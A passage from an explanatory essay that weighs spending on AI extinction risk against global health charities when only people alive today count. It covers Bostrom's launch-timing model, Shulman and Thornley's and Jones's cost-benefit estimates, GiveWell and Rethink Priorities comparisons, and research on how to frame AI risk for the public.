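Another reader tested how much this would matter by rerunning Bostrom's model with people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the recommended delay rises from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from 18.6% to about 6%. Each person's life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to about 1,008. If people would give up half, every launch in the basic model comes at least 28 years later. A very small amount of concern for the future is enough to overturn the advice to hurry,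 because living people gain so much expected life in the model that they can give up some of it and still gain a great deal.

#### Whether AI would cure ageing

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years. Bostrom says he chose the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, and he advises readers not to dwell on exact figures. But the best launch date depends heavily on how many years people would gain. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the formula's delay for a starting risk of 20% would rise from eight months to almost eleven years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6%.

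The average also doesn't show who benefits. If only one person in ten received the treatment, and the rest still had 40 years left, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. Launching would raise the average at any risk below 77%, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no gain. Some readers added that a small group in control of a superintelligence could treat everyone else very badly for a very long time, which they considered worse than death. The paper's models don't include such outcomes.

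Ordinary medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, and people would then lose less by waiting. If they had 100 years left on average instead of 40, the formula would give a delay of almost nine years for a 20% risk. In Bostrom's example, people learn that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch in fifty years, when the risk would be minimal and most people now living would still be alive.

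One reader complained that the paper models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity research is. Bostrom replied that such research has moved slowly, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes this as another reason to put any pause as late as possible. It is also a reason to fund research on ageing now, since with each success living people would lose less by waiting for a safer launch.

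## What governments should spend if only living citizens count

Governments can also pay for work that makes advanced AI safer. They usually test such spending with *cost-benefit analysis*, which compares a policy's cost with the money value of its benefits to citizens. Two analyses of AI spending that count only living people give very different answers, and the smaller figure is much better supported. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley defend a package for the United States that costs $400 billion over ten years, with at most $10 billion of that going to AI work. Charles Jones's main estimate is 15.8% of GDP a year, or about $4.6 trillion for the United States.

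### How agencies put a price on a risk of death

Suppose a safety feature lowers each buyer's risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, and people will pay $1,420 for it. If 10,000 people buy it, they pay $14.2 million in total, and on average one fewer of them dies. The value of a statistical life, which Jones used to work out his risk cutoffs, is then $14.2 million. It is a price for small changes in risk spread over many people and does not measure what any particular person's life is worth.

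The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that same figure, $14.2 million, for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department increases it as prices and incomes rise.

Researchers estimate what people will pay to reduce their risk of death by surveying them or by observing their choices, such as buying smoke alarms and bike helmets or taking dangerous jobs for higher wages. According to Shulman and Thornley, American agencies rely mainly on wage data and European agencies mainly on surveys.

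An agency can then test whether guard rails on a mountain road are worth their cost. If the rails cost $100 million and would prevent ten deaths, the benefit is $142 million and the plan passes. If they would prevent only five, it fails. Agencies also discount benefits that come later. At 7% a year, the highest rate American agencies normally use, a life saved in ten years counts for about half as much as a life saved now.

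Since the 1980s, presidents have required agencies to run this test on major regulations, and courts have struck down some rules because an agency ignored the results. But governments do not always use it. In January, Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop calculating the dollar value of better health when it sets air pollution limits. Congress can also fund or refuse a programme without the test.

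### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates, which imply a 17% chance that AI, an engineered pandemic or nuclear war will cause a global catastrophe in the next century. That is about 1.85% per decade, and it means each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

They then list measures that the US government could pay for. Most of the money goes to stopping pandemics.

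| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other defences against pandemics | $176.4 billion |
| A network that checks rivers and sewage for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A stronger Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

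Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion to be cautious. They assume that the whole package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because they expect such a catastrophe to kill five people in nine, each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points, and in a population of 330 million that saves

0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 lives.

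Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so their share is worth about $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs.

Several of these choices understate the benefit. With the current value of $14.2 million per life, the same package is worth about $1.3 trillion, of which about $1 trillion goes to people already alive. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of how much the risk would fall. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

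They also leave out everyone who lives abroad. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save five million lives worldwide in expectation, fewer than 4% of them American. A $1 trillion measure that achieved the same reduction would fail the test for the United States alone but could pass for a group of countries that shared the cost.

A stricter test, often used in medicine, is a treatment's cost per *quality-adjusted life year*, which is one year of life weighted by its quality for the person living it. If each such year is worth $100,000, Shulman and Thornley value the package at $412 billion. If 80% of that value goes to people already alive, their share is about $330 billion, which is less than $400 billion and barely more than the itemized total. At $50,000 a year, a threshold that American researchers often cite, the package fails this test. Shulman and Thornley reply that nobody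 has updated the $50,000 figure for inflation or economic growth since the mid-1990s.

### What the AI money would have to achieve

AI accounts for more than half of the danger in this calculation but only about 3% of the cost. We can therefore learn little about AI spending from the result for the whole package, and it is more useful to test the $10 billion for AI separately.

The pandemic measures may be worth their cost of about $30 billion a year even without counting any effect on AI risk. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points is worth about $32 billion a year.

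On the cautious assumptions that gave $517 billion for living Americans, $10 billion of AI work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by about one in 50,000. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over the century is roughly 1% per decade, so the work would need to remove only about 1/500 of the decade's risk.

The same $10 billion is much harder to justify on a sceptic's estimate of the risk. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier project put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.12% by 2100, or about 0.016% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. The spending would then have to remove about an eighth of the decade's risk. That might still be possible, but it would no longer be easy.

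Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds like this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this "a low bar", but do not show that the package would achieve this 0.1-point reduction in risk. No past programme offers a way to check the figure, though it sounds modest at about a twentieth of the decade's risk.

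They also argue that a policy based on this test would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one.

### From Covid to 15.8% of GDP

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with Covid, which killed about 0.3% of the people it infected. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP as they stayed home and businesses closed. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade, so Jones suggests a similar effort could be worthwhile.

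Jones admits that the comparison has limits, since the pandemic was short and nobody showed that 4% was the right amount. The comparison also supports less spending than it first seems to. If a 0.3% risk justifies giving up 4% of one year's GDP, a 1% risk justifies giving up about 13%, or about 1.3% a year for ten years.

The rest of the argument uses the value of a statistical life. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. American GDP per person is about $85,000, so people should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove that risk.

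How much they should actually spend depends on three factors. Let *s* be the share of income that goes to safety. Then, at the best level of spending,

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For a first rough answer, Jones uses 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 for the value of life ($10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year). Multiplying these gives the share of GDP that people should spend, about 1.8%.

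The full model gives much larger numbers. In its baseline, AI has a one-time 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, optimal spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

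Jones then runs ten million simulations in which the risk ranges from zero to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in 33.1% of the simulations, because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose. When the risk can be as high as 10%, it rises to 20.7%.

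### Why the large figure does not add up

The baseline result conflicts with Jones's starting calculation. If removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000. But 15.8% of $85,000 is $13,400, and people pay that every year for ten years. The total is $134,000, about four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

The March 2025 draft of the paper appears to mix up its units. Its equations use all ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year to calculate what people give up.

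If the cost is counted in every year, the baseline answer changes to spending nothing. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and Jones calculates that removing that half is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, after allowing for discounting and for people being ten years older. Spending 1% of a year's GDP removes about 0.7% of that half, which is worth 0.42% of a year's GDP. So the first dollar spent on safety returns 42 cents, and later dollars return less.

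With the same correction and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the one-time risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. If the risk stays at 1% but people also care about one future generation, the best amount is about 2.5% of GDP a year. The choice of who counts therefore matters more with the correction than in Jones's version, where the best amount is very large either way.

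The risk figure depends on what a misaligned system would do. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work like Jones's for assuming that such a system would harm people without considering its incentives to harm or help them.

### How much the first billion dollars would do

The correction does not show that governments should spend nothing on AI safety, because it depends on Jones's assumption that removing half of the removable risk would take a year's GDP, about $29 trillion. On that assumption, $1 billion removes about 1/80,000 of the total risk. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes, which would make the money about 800 times as effective.

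If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, then on Greaves and MacAskill's assumption, spending $1 billion to reduce that risk saves about 34,000 American lives in expectation, worth $340 billion at $10 million each. On Jones's assumption, it saves about 40 lives, worth $400 million. The spending is one of the best investments a government could make on the first estimate and loses money on the second, but neither estimate is based on data.

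Both could be roughly right about different amounts of money, because the first billion dollars pays for the most promising research and the thousandth billion has to go to whatever is left. In Jones's model, effectiveness falls only slowly as spending grows, so the model cannot represent a case in which a small budget helps a lot and a huge one adds little. That case seems the most likely, and it supports spending tens of billions of dollars but not trillions.

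### Using small risks to value the death of everyone

Economists measure the value of a statistical life from risks of death of around one in 10,000. People's willingness to pay cannot keep rising in proportion to the risk. If it did, someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 million to avoid certain death, but hardly anyone has that much money.

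This is more of a problem for Jones, who starts from a 1% risk, than for Shulman and Thornley. Their package lowers each American's risk by about one in 18,000 a year, which is well within the range economists study. It costs each American about $120 a year. Jones's model partly accounts for the problem, because each further dollar people give up hurts them more than the last.

A deeper difficulty is that these are prices for risking death while everyone else lives on. A roofer who takes a dangerous job for higher pay knows that if he falls, his children will probably grow up, and his life insurance will help support them. His extra pay shows what he wants for risking his own life, but not what he would want for a risk that his children would die with him.

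An agency could add the value of the children's own lives, as Shulman and Thornley's total already does, but that would still leave out what the roofer would pay to protect them. The manner of death may matter too. British and American officials have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths in accidents, because cancer is usually a worse way to die, and Shulman and Thornley think the same applies to starving after a nuclear war. These omissions suggest the standard figure is too low for a catastrophe. But nobody has measured by how much, and a government that picked its own multiplier could justify almost any budget.

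### What people spend now

Spending on AI safety has grown quickly. Shulman and Thornley put it at less than $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the field, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

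The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the main donors, lists about $1.8 billion in expected grants for 2026. Many of its numbers are best guesses, it counts some money twice, and it leaves out governments' and AI companies' own spending. Goldman Sachs puts AI-related investment worldwide at about $1 trillion in 2026.

| | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| AI work in Shulman and Thornley's package | up to $1 billion |
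| Donors' expected AI safety grants, 2026 | about $1.8 billion |
| 1% of American GDP | about $290 billion |
| AI-related investment worldwide, 2026 | about $1 trillion |
| 15.8% of American GDP | about $4.6 trillion |

Private donors are thus already on course to spend more than Shulman and Thornley proposed for AI. These donors may achieve some of the easiest gains before a government adds its own money, so Shulman and Thornley's estimate is less certain than when they wrote it. Yet companies invest more than $500 in AI for every dollar these donors give to safety.

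More money may be coming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, for causes that include helping society withstand harm from AI. The public grants it mentions are far smaller. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million for projects that protect important systems in society.

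### Whether money can buy safety on this scale

A government that budgeted $290 billion a year for AI safety would struggle to spend it well. Safety organizations already lack senior researchers who can train newcomers, and the number of people who understand the problem does not grow in proportion to the budget. Much of the money would probably go to higher salaries for the same people, or to ordinary AI research relabeled as safety research.

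Computing power is easier to buy, and AI systems can now do some of the research. But companies have a limited number of chips at any moment, so Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models safety as a question of how an AI company divides its chips. In Gan's starting case, the company uses half of them to develop more capable systems, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. Using more chips for safety research means worse service for customers or slower progress.

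Gan considers a plan that takes the extra computing power from customers and does more of the safety work early. While the company develops its most powerful systems, customers lose 11.5% of the value they would otherwise have got from its service. An original 75% risk of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% risk falls to 14%. Gan describes these numbers as results of a scenario built on judgements about risk, and they are no better evidence than Jones's of what safety research achieves. But they do suggest that a government could get more safety from a rule about how companies use their chips than from a large grant.

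Such a rule would need almost no public money, but it would still burden living people. Someone who uses AI to run a small business would get slower answers or pay higher prices, and a cost-benefit analysis would have to count that loss just as it would count a tax.

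## AI risk against global health and poverty when only living people count

A donor can spend money wherever it saves the most people, so AI safety may pass a government's cost-benefit test and still be a poor choice for a donor. At the official American value of $14.2 million per life, a programme that costs $1 million per life passes the test easily, but the same $1 million could save about 200 children in poor countries.

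GiveWell researches charities and recommends the ones that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, estimates that saving a life costs an average of $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with medicine that prevents malaria, $4,500 with cash payments to Nigerian parents who bring their babies for vaccination, and $5,500 with mosquito nets.

By that standard, Shulman and Thornley's package is expensive, at about $80,000 per life saved worldwide. But little of that money goes to AI safety, whose cost per life saved has to be calculated separately.

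### What $1 billion would have to achieve

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Suppose $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the chance that AI kills them all by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.99%. In expectation, it saves

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 lives,

at about $1,220 each, which is far cheaper than mosquito nets. To match a charity that saves a life for $5,000, the $1 billion has to save only 200,000 lives. The necessary cut in risk is

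200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.000024, or 0.0024 percentage points.

If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the work must remove about 1/4,000 of that risk, or about 1/50 if the chance is 0.12%, the sceptics' figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier project.

Guesses about what the money would achieve fall on both sides of this line. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. If the risk of extinction is 1%, saving a living person would then cost the $1,220 given above. At the 0.1% risk they assumed, it would cost $12,200, more than twice as much as with nets. On Jones's assumptions, it would cost about $1 million.

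### Changing one assumption at a time

The calculation so far treats all deaths alike and assumes that the catastrophe would come soon and kill everyone, and that the work makes it less likely. The table shows how much $1 billion must reduce the risk, under different assumptions, to match a charity that saves a life for $5,000.

| Assumption | Necessary cut, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, and each death counts equally | 0.0024 |
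| The catastrophe kills half of all people | 0.0049 |
| Years of life count, and the catastrophe comes soon | 0.0043 |
| Years of life count, and the catastrophe comes in thirty years | 0.011 |
| The work has a 30% chance of helping and a 10% chance of doing equal harm | 0.012 when it helps |
| Half die in thirty years, years of life count, and the work may fail or do harm | 0.11 when it helps |

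The second row uses Greenblatt's guess about how many people a takeover would kill. It ignores smaller disasters that the same work might prevent.

Counting years of life favours the health charities because they mostly save young children. A child saved at two might live another 70 years, while the average person alive today has about 40 left. If AI cured ageing, this advantage would almost disappear, because a two-year-old and a forty-year-old would both have centuries left to live.

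Delay matters more, because many of today's people will die before a later catastrophe. If they die at an even rate over the next 80 years, a catastrophe in thirty years takes only about 16 years of life from each of them on average. Someone who counts everyone alive when the catastrophe happens, including people born after today, can ignore most of this reduction.

AI can also shorten the lives that charities save. A contributor to the online discussion *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years?* treats a 20% chance of doom within twenty years as a discount of roughly 1% a year. If the danger continued at that rate, a child with 70 years ahead could expect to live about 49 of them. Nets would then cost about 40% more per year of life, a smaller change than most of those in the table.

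The fifth row accounts for the chance that safety research fails or backfires. The research could raise the risk by making AI systems easier to sell and so speeding up their development. With a 30% chance of helping and a 10% chance of doing equal harm, its average effect is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. If harm were as likely as help, even a very large possible benefit would not justify the spending.

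Together, these assumptions raise the necessary cut in risk to 0.11 percentage points when the work helps. That is about a hundredth of the risk if the risk is 10%, close to what Greaves and MacAskill supposed $1 billion would achieve, but more than a tenth if the risk is 1%.

#### How much the next dollar does

A common assumption about diminishing returns is that each doubling of the budget removes the same amount of risk, so a dollar does half as much good when the budget is twice as large. A commenter on Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* considers this the best guess, but doubts that such a new field necessarily has easy gains to use up.

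AI safety budgets have grown roughly eighteenfold since Shulman and Thornley made their estimate, so on the doubling assumption a dollar does about 1/18 as much good as before. If saving a living person cost $1,220 at the old budget, it costs about $22,000 now. The new figure may be too high, since researchers can now study far more capable systems and use AI to help with the work.

Donations to global health also have diminishing returns. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered funding programmes at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and its grants averaged sixteen times. An extra donation may therefore do about half as much good as the average one.

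### What published comparisons find

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made one of the first estimates that ignored future generations. Lewis considered all causes of extinction and assumed a total risk of 1% over the century, or 0.01% a year. Spending $1 billion in a year would remove a hundredth of that year's risk. With 7.6 billion people losing an average of 32.5 years each, extinction would cost 247 billion years of life, so a simple version of the sum is

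247 billion × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 247,000 years of life,

or about $4,000 a year of life. Lewis's own model, which allows for uncertainty in the inputs, gives an average cost of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. Mosquito nets cost about $80 per year of life if each child saved lives another 70 years.

Lewis concludes that reducing extinction risk is a good use of money on a person-affecting view, but probably not the best. It compares well with extra spending on health care in rich countries. The cost per year of life falls in proportion if the risk is higher or easier to reduce. But even if the risk is ten times as high, the cost still averages $920 per year of life, more than ten times the cost with bed nets.

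Lifland's estimate is more favourable. According to Rethink Priorities, Lifland estimated that saving a living person from an existential or global catastrophe costs $125 to $1,250, using rough but common assumptions. Lifland still thought that prioritising this work over other causes probably required some concern for future generations. If returns diminish as described above and the budget has grown eighteenfold, the range rises to about $2,250 to $22,500, which includes the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities.

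#### Rethink Priorities' models

A 2023 report by Laura Duffy for the research group Rethink Priorities compares mosquito nets with twelve hypothetical projects that reduce existential risk. It counts everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years, including grandchildren and possibly great-great-grandchildren. The table shows four of the projects, and its last column counts only people alive now, with 40 years of life each.

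| Project | Expected cut in risk per $1 billion, in percentage points | Years of life per $1,000, next few generations | Years of life per $1,000, living people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of any effect, which is good 55% of the time | 0.002 | 13 | 7 |
| 90% chance of any effect, which is good 55% of the time | 0.008 | 88 | 26 |
| 90% chance of any effect, which is good 90% of the time | 0.016 | 188 | 52 |
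| Same chances, but a larger effect | 0.072 | 844 | 236 |
| Mosquito nets | – | 19 | 19 |

Duffy regards the first project as extremely plausible and the fourth as possible but not conservative. When only living people count, nets are far better than the first project and nearly as good as the second, but the fourth is still about twelve times as good as nets. The comparison depends on which project best represents real AI safety work, and Duffy chose the inputs by judgement.

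Rethink Priorities also built a cross-cause model that compares projects in health, animal welfare and existential risk. The original version has a default horizon of 1,000 years, so most of the people it counts are not yet alive. It simulates each project many times. Rethink Priorities reports that existential risk work has no benefit in many runs, because the catastrophe either would not have happened even without the work or happens despite it, and that the work causes extinction in some runs.

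In May 2026, the group launched a fund that divides donations using a newer model, in which Rethink Priorities combines 14 sets of moral and factual assumptions and gives 30% of the weight to five that ignore all effects more than 100 years away. The model also reduces the value of work outside AI by 40%, since AI might kill the people other charities help or make those charities' work unnecessary. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities calls the 40% an approximation based on informal conversations. For a charity that saves a life for $5,000, the reduction raises the effective cost per life to about $8,300.

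According to Davis, even a 90% reduction would not send much more of the fund's money to AI, partly because of diminishing returns and caution about long shots. The fund also counts animals and future people, so this result does not directly apply to the view that only living people count. But Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* separates years of life saved from years that people born later will live, so a user can count only the first. This choice matters because, as Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* explains, global health does well over the first twenty years, while effects after the first century dominate the results for some work on extinction.

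Few groups publish newer estimates for particular AI safety organizations. In April 2026, a contributor from the funding platform Manifund mentioned in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* one analysis of people who make AI safety videos, and said that no others were on the way. Although researchers can count a video's viewers, they cannot observe how much those viewers reduce the chance of extinction.

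### Measured effects against uncertain odds

The evidence for health charities is far better than the evidence for AI safety work. GiveWell calls the evidence for malaria medicine and nets "exceptionally strong", because many high-quality studies have found large effects. Charities also monitor their programmes, so they can find out if families are not using their nets and adjust the programme. AI safety researchers can test a method on today's systems, but they may not learn whether it works on a superintelligence until a failure would be fatal.

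A contributor to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* says nobody can estimate an organization's effect on extinction risk with anything like GiveWell's rigour. People would have to invent some of the inputs, and different inputs would give radically different results. The contributor still wants more such estimates, because making them forces people to state what they believe.

Poor evidence also makes the best-looking projects seem better than they are. Suppose a donor considers twenty AI projects that would each save a life for $5,000, but each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The most attractive project might appear to save a life for $500. A donor should therefore want an AI project to look several times better than nets before choosing it. The example at $1,220 a life looks about four times better, which may not be enough.

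Defenders of AI safety can reply that an effect may be large even if nobody can measure it in advance. GiveWell (2026) reports that 71% of the money it directed in 2025, or $303 million, went to programmes other than its top charities, which are its best-studied. Some of its support pays for advice to governments, whose effect on deaths is harder to measure than that of bed nets. This is a reason to reject a rule of funding only what trials have tested, but it does not make a guess about AI as reliable as an estimate of the effect of health care advice.

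#### Refusing the gamble

Some donors would prefer to fund bed nets even if they trusted the odds. A $1 billion project that cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points has one chance in 10,000 of preventing extinction, and otherwise it saves nobody. The same money spent on health would almost certainly save many thousands of children. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* lists risk aversion among the reasons not to put a whole fund into AI safety, along with the speculative nature of much AI work and the needs of people suffering now.

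In Duffy's report, the effect of a donor's caution depends on what the donor most wants to avoid. If that is wasting money or doing harm, even slight caution makes a project worse than doing nothing when any effect it has is 45% likely to be harmful. A donor who is especially worried about terrible outcomes for the world will instead find preventing extinction more attractive relative to bed nets, just as a family may buy fire insurance even though its house will probably never burn down.

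The second kind of caution seems to fit the aim of helping people better than the wish to have made a difference oneself does. But harm affects other people as well as the donor's record, so the risk of causing it is still a good reason to avoid AI projects that could easily backfire.

*Most donors get risk wrong* recommends a compromise in which about 70% of donations go to low-risk charities with good evidence, 20–30% to funds that take more risks, and up to 10% directly to long shots. Investors spread their savings because a large loss would hurt them badly. That reason does not apply to someone giving $1,000, whose gift barely changes how much good the next dollar does in either field. If one option clearly saves more people in expectation, splitting the gift saves fewer. Splitting makes more sense for a donor with hundreds of millions of dollars, who could exhaust the best opportunities,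 or for someone who is unsure how much weight to give to risk.

### Priority to the worst off

Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly children under five in sub-Saharan Africa. A child who dies at two has had almost no life, and probably a poor one, while a typical victim of an AI catastrophe would already have lived for decades. Prioritarians would therefore give extra weight to saving the child. If each year of the child's life counted three times as much, $1 billion of AI work would have to cut the risk by about 0.013 points, instead of 0.0043, to match the charities.

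An AI catastrophe would kill poor children too. About 650 million people are under five, so cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 65,000 young children in expectation. That is fewer than the 200,000 lives that $1 billion could save at $5,000 each, and many of the 65,000 live in rich or middle-income countries. Someone who cared only about very young children would favor AI work only if the same money cut the risk by more than about 0.03 points. Someone who gave them only moderate priority would also have to count everyone else the catastrophe would kill.

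Poverty also harms people without killing them. Cash can help a family repair its roof or keep a daughter in school, while AI safety work does nothing for that family this year unless it prevents a catastrophe. A full comparison should include the benefits of cash that are left out of the cost per life saved. It should also include what safe AI might later do for poor families, such as making medicine cheaper, although they would have to wait and might never benefit.

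### The claims of particular people

A donor may feel a stronger duty to a sick child in front of her than to billions of people who might die in a catastrophe, but that feeling does not by itself favor malaria charities, whose donors usually do not know whom they save either. Protecting a child with malaria medicine costs about $7, so the $4,000 that saves one life protects about 570 children, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them would have died.

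The children still have a stronger individual claim than most people threatened by AI. Each child's risk of death falls by about one in 570, while a 0.01-percentage-point cut in extinction risk lowers each person's risk by one in 10,000. Each child therefore stands to gain about 17 times as much, which favors the children if we compare claims one at a time, as some contractualists do.

However, comparing people one at a time ignores how many there are. Suppose a city can either pay for an operation that saves one patient from certain death or repair a faulty water system that gives each of a million residents a one-in-1,000 risk of dying, but not both. The patient has by far the strongest individual claim, but the repair saves a thousand people in expectation. Most people would probably repair the water system, even though nobody could identify anyone it would save.

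## Which framing persuades which audience

Anyone asking for an AI safety law or a donation has to decide which loss to talk about. Guesses about what persuades people are often wrong, though many advocates have firm opinions about it. In 2024, Rethink Priorities ran three studies of how the public reacts to different descriptions of such causes. Before publishing, it invited people on a prediction market to forecast six of the results, and they got four wrong.

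### What advocates believe

In 2022, people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, argued about how to introduce AI risk to newcomers. Many introductions began with the moral importance of people in the distant future. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, thought this was a poor way to start. One well-known estimate at the time put the chance of transformative AI by 2052 at 50%, so misaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know". People can care about that without having a view on the distant future. Alexander also thought that this warning leads people to argue about the most important question, whether the danger is real.

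Alexander claimed that the two views rarely lead to different decisions. He had to invent a case in which they do, a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and preventing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only living people, but preventing the war is clearly better on the long-future view. He doubted that anyone would ever face such a choice.

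*Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (Neel Nanda, 2022) argues for leaving moral philosophy out of introductions to existential risk, because every additional claim gives a listener another reason to reject the pitch. Nanda worked on AI safety, but he was sceptical of total utilitarianism and gave living people priority over people in the distant future. He thought two claims were enough to justify work like his: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that pandemics and biological weapons have at least a 0.1% chance. He accepted that moral philosophy may matter much more to people who think the risks are smaller.

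Some readers thought Nanda's two claims were not enough to persuade people. A newcomer also needs a reason to believe that safety work would reduce the danger, and someone who already campaigns against factory farming can reply that their cause is important and neglected too.

In a reply under Alexander's post, MacAskill preferred to promote longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed. He warned against persuading people to adopt a means when they don't share the goal. For example, people who give up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many chickens to replace one cow. Similarly, people who work on AI safety to save their own lives might lose interest if AI progress slowed. They might also decide that the chance of an extremely long life was worth a small risk, and start pushing for faster AI. The second worry looks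 more serious since Bostrom calculated in 2026 that, if only people alive today count, it is often best to delay AI only briefly.

Other replies drew on personal experience. A psychology professor suspected that fear gets newcomers' attention but wears down people already working on the problem, who need a hopeful picture of the future to keep going. Someone who often talked to newcomers found that they took longtermism seriously more readily than the idea that AI might kill them.

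### What advocates say in public

Most public warnings don't mention the distant future. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People could sign it without agreeing on why extinction would be bad. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, refers to the deaths of living people.

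SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that a senior safety researcher at a large AI company warned in September 2026 of a more than one in ten chance that AI would kill every human within ten years. Nearly all the victims of a catastrophe that soon would be people alive today.

Politicians can be vaguer about which harm they mean. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the United States had rules to stop AI from doing "grave harm". A voter could take "grave harm" to mean extinction, unemployment or a chatbot that harms a child.

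### What researchers have measured

In a Rethink Priorities study, about 1,200 British adults rated several causes and ideas from 1 (dislike a great deal) to 7 (like a great deal). The last column shows the estimated number of people who would rate AI safety above each of the others.

| Idea | Average rating | Would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Reducing global catastrophic risks | 5.95 | 51% |
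| Effective giving (using evidence to choose charities) | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Longtermism also did badly among about 2,100 Americans, whether they saw only the word, only a description, or both. The description said that influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" is a key moral priority.

These results count against using the word "longtermism" in a leaflet, but they are weaker evidence against the idea. The British average of 4.75 is above the neutral point of 4, so people mildly liked it. The American descriptions also differed in more than their dates. The one for catastrophic risks listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, while the one for longtermism named no particular danger, so people may have preferred the first because it was more concrete.

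Messages about the future did better in an earlier set of tests by the same group. According to MacAskill, one of the three most successful messages warned of the danger to "your children or grandchildren". Another called for a good future for "our children's children" and their children, and the third mentioned both pandemics and humanity's long-term future. A reader replied that at least two of the three were mainly about risk, so the danger may have persuaded people more than the mention of later generations did. None of the three was about AI. When the researchers asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI ranked last.

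#### Extinction against jobs and children

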